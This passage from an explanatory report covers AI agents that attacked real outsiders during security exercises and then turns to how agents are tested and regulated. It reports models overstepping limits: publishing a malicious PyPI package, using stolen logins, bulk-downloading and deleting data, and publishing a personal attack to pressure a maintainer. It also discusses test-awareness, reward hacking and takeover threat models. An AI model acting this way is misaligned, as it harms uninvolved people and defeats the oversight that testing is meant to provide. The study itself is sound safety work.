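
The team also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 21%, it cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, though it had found the project by searching for that theme. The researchers saw no equally bad arguments for the maintainer being real. They conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depend partly on whether they let the task continue. If so, it would be wrong to call what happened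 an honest mistake.

### When the targets suffered real effects

Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests, and in some of them the agents did more than those at the institute. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four exercises, all built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by later searching about 141,000 records. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

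In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. To check how reasonable that was, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from real systems. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but withdrew that description after this analysis.

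Claude Opus 4.7 most clearly misjudged what it was permitted to do. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

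An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. It may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. The test was at fault as well as the model, because the exercise gave it no way to stop.

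At least one case comes from ordinary use. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that proposed code for matplotlib, a popular charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. The attack harmed the maintainer's reputation, and its target was almost certain to notice it. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether it came from the model's training or from instructions that the agent's owner had written.

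### How often models do it in simulations

A few incidents can't show how often this happens, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 100 simulated scenarios. Each gives the model a security exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier attempts that failed. The model can keep working on the permitted target or attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. A language model simulates the whole environment, so nothing reaches the real internet. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

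| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
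| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both scores of zero are weaker evidence of safety than they look. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it found no workable way to attack, so it might attack where doing so is easier. Opus 5.5 held back on principle, but recent Claude models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

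The figures for two other models are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have attacked more often with more room.

Anthropic's own simulations produced different rates. In a replica of the exercise behind the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models ranked in the same order in the institute's tests, but the lower rates there were 1% or less. Much of the gap may come from test design, because Anthropic's tests included an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Rates from either benchmark apply to that kind of exercise and don't estimate the chance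 that an agent will attack someone while it books a flight or fixes a spreadsheet.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the lower rates of newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training.

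### Does training for helpfulness erode safety training?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and also reward them for finishing long tasks. Rewarding task completion could weaken the refusal training. The model might lose what it had learned about harm, or it might keep that knowledge but not apply it while working.

The replays at the institute fit the second possibility better. Six of the seven models in its main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people, so they could still recognise the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that asking about the harm draws attention to it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attack runs contained explicit reasoning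 about harm to real people or systems.

The size of the gap between models' answers and their behaviour also depends on how the question is worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic tracked biased reasoning, its term for selectively reading evidence in ways that justify an action, during its reinforcement learning runs. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct made biased reasoning rarer on a separate test. This is evidence against a steady decline in safety during training, though it concerns one trait at one company and doesn't measure attacks.

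Erosion can happen when the reward favours harmful behaviour, as it did for the Llama model trained on simulated users' ratings. The behaviour that is rewarded may matter more than whether training aims at helpfulness.

### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

The argument that reinforcement learning causes misbehavior is strongest for reward hacking. When an agent finds leftover answers and the checker accepts them, training makes the agent more likely to search for such answers again. That is enough to explain the behavior, although DeepSeek's account doesn't include a comparison with models trained in other ways.

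The argument is less direct for attacks on outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues propose that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps to finish the task. In a simulated exercise, deciding that anything is allowed may be the quickest way to succeed, and it harms nobody. But the researchers had no access to details of the training process, and they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. Anthropic, which had that access, found no single root cause. It also found that some training environments reduce biased reasoning, which shows that reinforcement learning can reduce such reasoning as well as increase it.

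Instructions clearly matter. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents listed which systems were permitted targets. The institute's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In a replay that tested something close to this, the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 statements. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from all 25 without the section.

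Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise the three runs in which the model continued despite an explicit ban, and these are worrying. But the model stopped in the other 22 runs, which suggests that an explicit ban is far more effective than information about who might be hurt. The ban appeared in a summary of the model's own earlier work, and it might have had more effect in the original instructions.

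Loose permissions made the harm possible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the institute "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off, which places the responsibility on the people who ran the test. Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. But open access can't explain why Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action so much more often than other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of access and did so in only one of 35 runs, and five other models did so in none.

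Test design also contributed to the rule-breaking. Some of UK AISI's prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, and the institute thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Greater ability may also be part of the explanation. Attempted deliveries rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. If a weaker model holds back only because an attack looks too difficult, a more capable successor with the same values may attack more often.

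Pretraining is the hardest explanation to rule out. Models learn about hacking, fake identities and pressure campaigns from ordinary text before anyone rewards them for completing a task. Researchers can't separate this influence from that of reinforcement learning by comparing finished models, because developers changed many things between one model and the next. They would need to test a single model on the same scenarios, with the same instructions and permissions, using versions saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. Anthropic partly did this when it checked for biased reasoning, and it did not find the increase expected under the simplest argument that reinforcement learning is to blame.

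## What testing and rules apply before an agent acts on the world?

The agents that attacked real companies in 2026 were taking tests meant to find such behaviour before release. Developers normally limit this danger by testing in stages, starting where a failure does no damage and giving the agent more contact with the real world each time it passes.

### From the simulator to full release

Teams usually test an agent in simulation first, because they can repeat the same collision many times without hurting anyone. But these tests miss problems caused by anything the simulator leaves out. The simulator used for the Delft racing drone, for example, predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly.

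Next, engineers use logs from the old controller to estimate how the new policy would have performed, often with importance weights. These estimates become unreliable when a task takes many decisions. Suppose the new policy always takes the same action in a given situation, and the old controller chose that action 90% of the time. Over 50 decisions, the two agree throughout in only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$ of runs, so a log of 10,000 runs contains about 50 that show what the new policy would have done from start to finish.

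In the third stage, often called shadow mode, the new policy receives live observations and the software records what it would have done, while the old controller still chooses the actions. This exposes slow computation, faulty sensor inputs and surprising choices, but not what those choices would lead to. If the new policy would have sent a warehouse robot left and the old controller sends it right, the next camera image comes from the right-hand aisle. Similarly, a recommender in shadow mode gets no user reactions to its own recommendations.

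A limited release runs the policy on a few robots or for a small share of users. Slow harms may not appear before it ends, and some problems appear only at scale. Five robots, for example, rarely block one another's way in a warehouse where 500 would. The measure of success can also be wrong, as it was when users in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Full release exposes the policy to situations too rare to have come up earlier, so companies need to monitor it and be able to restore the old version quickly.

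Some systems can't go through every stage of testing. A new humanoid robot has no logs from an older controller. A computer-use agent on a live website can run in the background only until its first click, because every later page depends on that click.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes 600 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{600}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

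$$(1-p)^{600} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.005$$

So at 95% confidence, the robot could still fail as often as once in 200 attempts. At that confidence level, $n$ trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about $3/n$.

If the robot fails 15 times in 600, the observed rate $\hat p$ is 2.5%. One standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

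With $n = 600$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5% to 4.1%. The fleet-trained robots failed 16 times in 600 trials, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 4.3%. That failure rate is an average over five tasks. For stool assembly alone, with 8 failures in 120 trials, the interval is 3.4% to 12.6%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a robot fails only in dim light and all 600 trials took place under the same bright lamp, the record contains almost no information about that failure.

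Testing for rare catastrophes takes far more trials. To show with the same confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in a million attempts, a team needs about 3 million attempts without an injury, or about 4.7 million if one injury occurs. At the 24 attempts a minute that the 96-robot fleet managed, 3 million attempts would take 87 days of nonstop work. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 238 years. Even one injury in a million attempts may be too many, since 10,000 robots making 500 attempts a day each would injure five people a day.

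Engineers can greatly reduce the number of test runs by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose someone steps into the robot's path once in 10,000 deliveries, and the robot hits them 1% of the time. That is one collision in a million deliveries. If a team stages the situation with a dummy, 300 runs without a collision are enough to show, with about 95% confidence, that the robot hits someone in its path at most 1% of the time. To calculate the overall collision rate, the team still has to know how often people step out, and the method covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Physical limits, such as a motor too weak to break a bone, help with the others because they hold whichever policy controls the robot.

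### Approving a policy that keeps changing

All of this evidence belongs to the version that took the tests. Cursor releases a new Composer about every five hours, which would be roughly 1,750 versions a year if the cycle never stopped. Suppose each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that the automated tests miss. The chance of a year without such a fault would be

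$$0.999^{1750} \approx 17\%$$

The short cycle also lets Cursor repair faults quickly. Relying on quick repairs is reasonable when a fault causes a bad code edit, but it is a poor approach when a fault can injure someone.

One way to address this problem is to approve fixed limits on an agent's actions instead of a fixed policy. Pinterest's bidding agent can keep learning, but it can choose only among nine small adjustments, and a robot's speed limit stays the same after every update. The limits still need testing against new policies. A learned filter may work well on one policy's commands and fail on the next policy's, much as the Blocker failed when the Road Runner agent began dying in an unfamiliar way.

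### Could a capable agent pass every test?

Testing an agent is useful only if it behaves roughly the same in the test as it will in use. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that testers can't rely on this with sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the ones they expect to better serve a goal over a long period. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon are the main example.

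*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from Berkeley's CHAI, describes a dilemma in testing whether an agent would escape human control. Testers have to give the agent a chance to escape, but a real chance is dangerous and a capable agent may recognise a fake one. If the agent also plans ahead, it has a reason to behave well until it is in use.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose the testers begin with a 20% suspicion that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes. A dangerous one passes when it recognises the test, which happens with probability $r$, and otherwise gives itself away. After $n$ passes in independent tests,

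$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{0.2\,r^n}{0.2\,r^n + 0.8}$$

With $r = 0.9$, 50 tests reduce the suspicion to about 0.13%, but with $r = 1$ it stays at 20% no matter how many tests are run. Real tests also share clues, such as an implausible company name, so 50 similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

The argument depends on a reason to expect dangerous behaviour, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen and Hutter retell it in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the reading becomes the agent's reward. The agent's observations so far fit two hypotheses, that reward depends on the number on the box or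 that it depends on the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, so the agent's best plan from then on is to control what the camera sees.

How far ahead the agent plans determines whether this experiment pays. Say the agent usually earns 0.6 per step, gives the camera hypothesis a 1% probability and would lose 0.1 in total by stopping to test it. If the hypothesis is right, the paper adds 0.4 at every later step, so the expected gain over $N$ steps is

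$$0.01 \times 0.4 \times N = 0.004N$$

Over ten steps the gain is 0.04, less than the experiment costs. Over a million steps it is 4,000.

People might take the paper away, so an agent maximizing long-run reward would also gain by making sure they can't. Some risk to the camera always remains, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for people to live on.

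That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to form hypotheses at least as well as people do and run experiments whenever the information is worth what it gives up to get it. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis, and experiments must require it to give up little. It must also have some way to gain control of its reward and be able to beat the people who try to stop it.

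The best-known objection is that reward shapes a network during training but need not become what the trained network values, as Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A robot rewarded for deliveries might come to pursue deliveries rather than reward. In a later update, Turner distinguishes tampering with the reward signal from finding unintended ways to complete a task, such as writing the expected answers to a test into the code. Language models often do the second. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

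In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen argues that an agent able to handle unfamiliar tasks has to learn its goal from what it observes, as a player learns the aim of a new video game from the score. The agent can then interfere with those observations. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without aiming for reward.

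Turner's essay and Cohen's 2022 argument partly concern different systems. The essay covers methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, while Cohen's argument concerns an agent that models the world and plans in it. The eight cases in 33,000 come from a model that falls well short of Cohen's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about an agent that meets them. Turner has also become less confident in part of the essay's argument, because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen a tendency to seek it.

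Another objection is that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through lives that people actually live. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have affected human instincts, but a learning algorithm with a good model of the world could test its policy on imagined sperm banks beforehand.

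Better fakes might work on the most advanced agents for years and then fail with the first agent that saw through them, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast. Using weaker agents as guards has a similar problem, because a stronger agent could offer them all the reward they can get. Cohen is more hopeful about agents with short horizons. In one design, an agent talks to a person in a sealed room and receives its last reward before the door opens, so nothing it causes outside can earn it more reward. Such an agent would be awkward to use, because all its work would reach the world through that person.

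The argument doesn't fully apply to today's agents, since simulated tests still detected Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders. But the newer Claude models suspect that they are being tested, which makes a good test result less reliable long before any agent could take over the world.

Cohen and colleagues want governments to ban the development of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems, because regulators would have to judge capability by rough proxies, and says the rules should loosen as the science improves.

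### What the law requires

Current law mostly asks companies to assess a system before selling it, and then has to decide which later changes require another assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery, including safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. This last category covers only safety functions, so a learned policy that moves a robot arm doesn't trigger the compulsory outside assessment if a conventional sensor system stops the arm when someone comes close.

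The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that finished learning beforehand (Cristal Standards, 2025). Its ordinary meaning suggests the first reading. But most learned policies in robots are fixed before use, so under that reading the strictest procedure would not apply to most of the systems that seem to need it.

Updates raise a second problem. A "substantial modification", which can bring new legal duties, is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a danger in a way that calls for new guards or similar protection. A robot whose maker intended it to keep learning may therefore never be substantially modified in the legal sense. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined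 task and movement space, which is an example of approving a boundary.

The regulation leaves out road vehicles, aircraft, military and police machines, many household appliances, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It doesn't cover agents that are only software.

The EU's AI Act reaches further because it defines AI systems to include both frozen and adaptive ones. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and the safety of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning have to limit harmful feedback loops. They don't need a new assessment for changes they planned and documented at the first one.

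Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amending law, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until then, a learning robot can be sold under the Machinery Regulation without meeting them.

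Ordinary recommenders, bidding agents and pricing agents are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but that ban would be hard to apply to a slow change in someone's tastes. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind many computer-use agents, have to test them and report serious incidents. The act generally exempts research and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It might therefore not apply if a European company's agent mined cryptocurrency during training, as ROME did.

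For recommenders, the more important law is the EU's Digital Services Act, in full force since February 2024. Platforms have to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess risks to society at least once a year, and pay for independent audits. They must do another risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It is unclear whether retraining a policy every day could count as such a launch. Small companies are exempt from most of the platform rules, and the recommender rules don't apply to dispatch or pricing agents.

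US rules for medical devices deal most directly with changes after approval. Since a 2022 amendment, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their risks. The maker of an insulin pump could then retrain its dosing software and, if the new version passed the agreed tests, release it without another application. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety still requires a new application.

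This model seems sensible for reinforcement learning because a company can commit to tests in advance, even though nobody can predict exactly what a retrained policy will do. The tests have to be good enough to find behaviour nobody expected. The rules apply only to products with a medical purpose, so they exclude warehouse robots, feeds and coding agents.

### Reward reports and what developers disclose

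In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed the reward report, a similar document for reinforcement learning in general. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* that the report records what a system optimizes and why, whom it affects, how it works, how its makers evaluated it and how they will maintain it. A log at the end lists every later change. For Composer, an entry might record the new penalty for invalid tool calls and the reason for it.

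The reports are meant to record effects that the reward leaves out. A news recommender trained on clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines, which changes the articles the recommender chooses from. Lambert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback. Designers can hardly predict such feedback, so they need to keep recording effects after release.

There is little evidence that companies use reward reports. Lambert and colleagues wrote example reports for the film recommender MovieLens, the game-playing system MuZero and a hypothetical self-driving policy for merging traffic. None of these is a company's own report on a product in use. Cursor's account of Composer's reward hacks contains some of the information a reward report would, but Cursor chose what to include.

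In the newest survey of what developers disclose, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used language-model agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They looked for eight kinds of safety information per agent and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information of all eight kinds, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had one each.

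The gaps matter most for products that act with little supervision. According to the index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. A test of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Four of the 30 products had no documented way for a user to stop them.

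The figures cover only what companies have published, and some may have run tests that they kept private. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The previous index, by Casper and colleagues, found external safety evaluations for 9% of its 67 systems, but comparing the two editions is risky because the earlier one included academic projects and narrower tools. The new edition covers chat assistants, browser agents and business software, so it has no figures for robots or recommenders.
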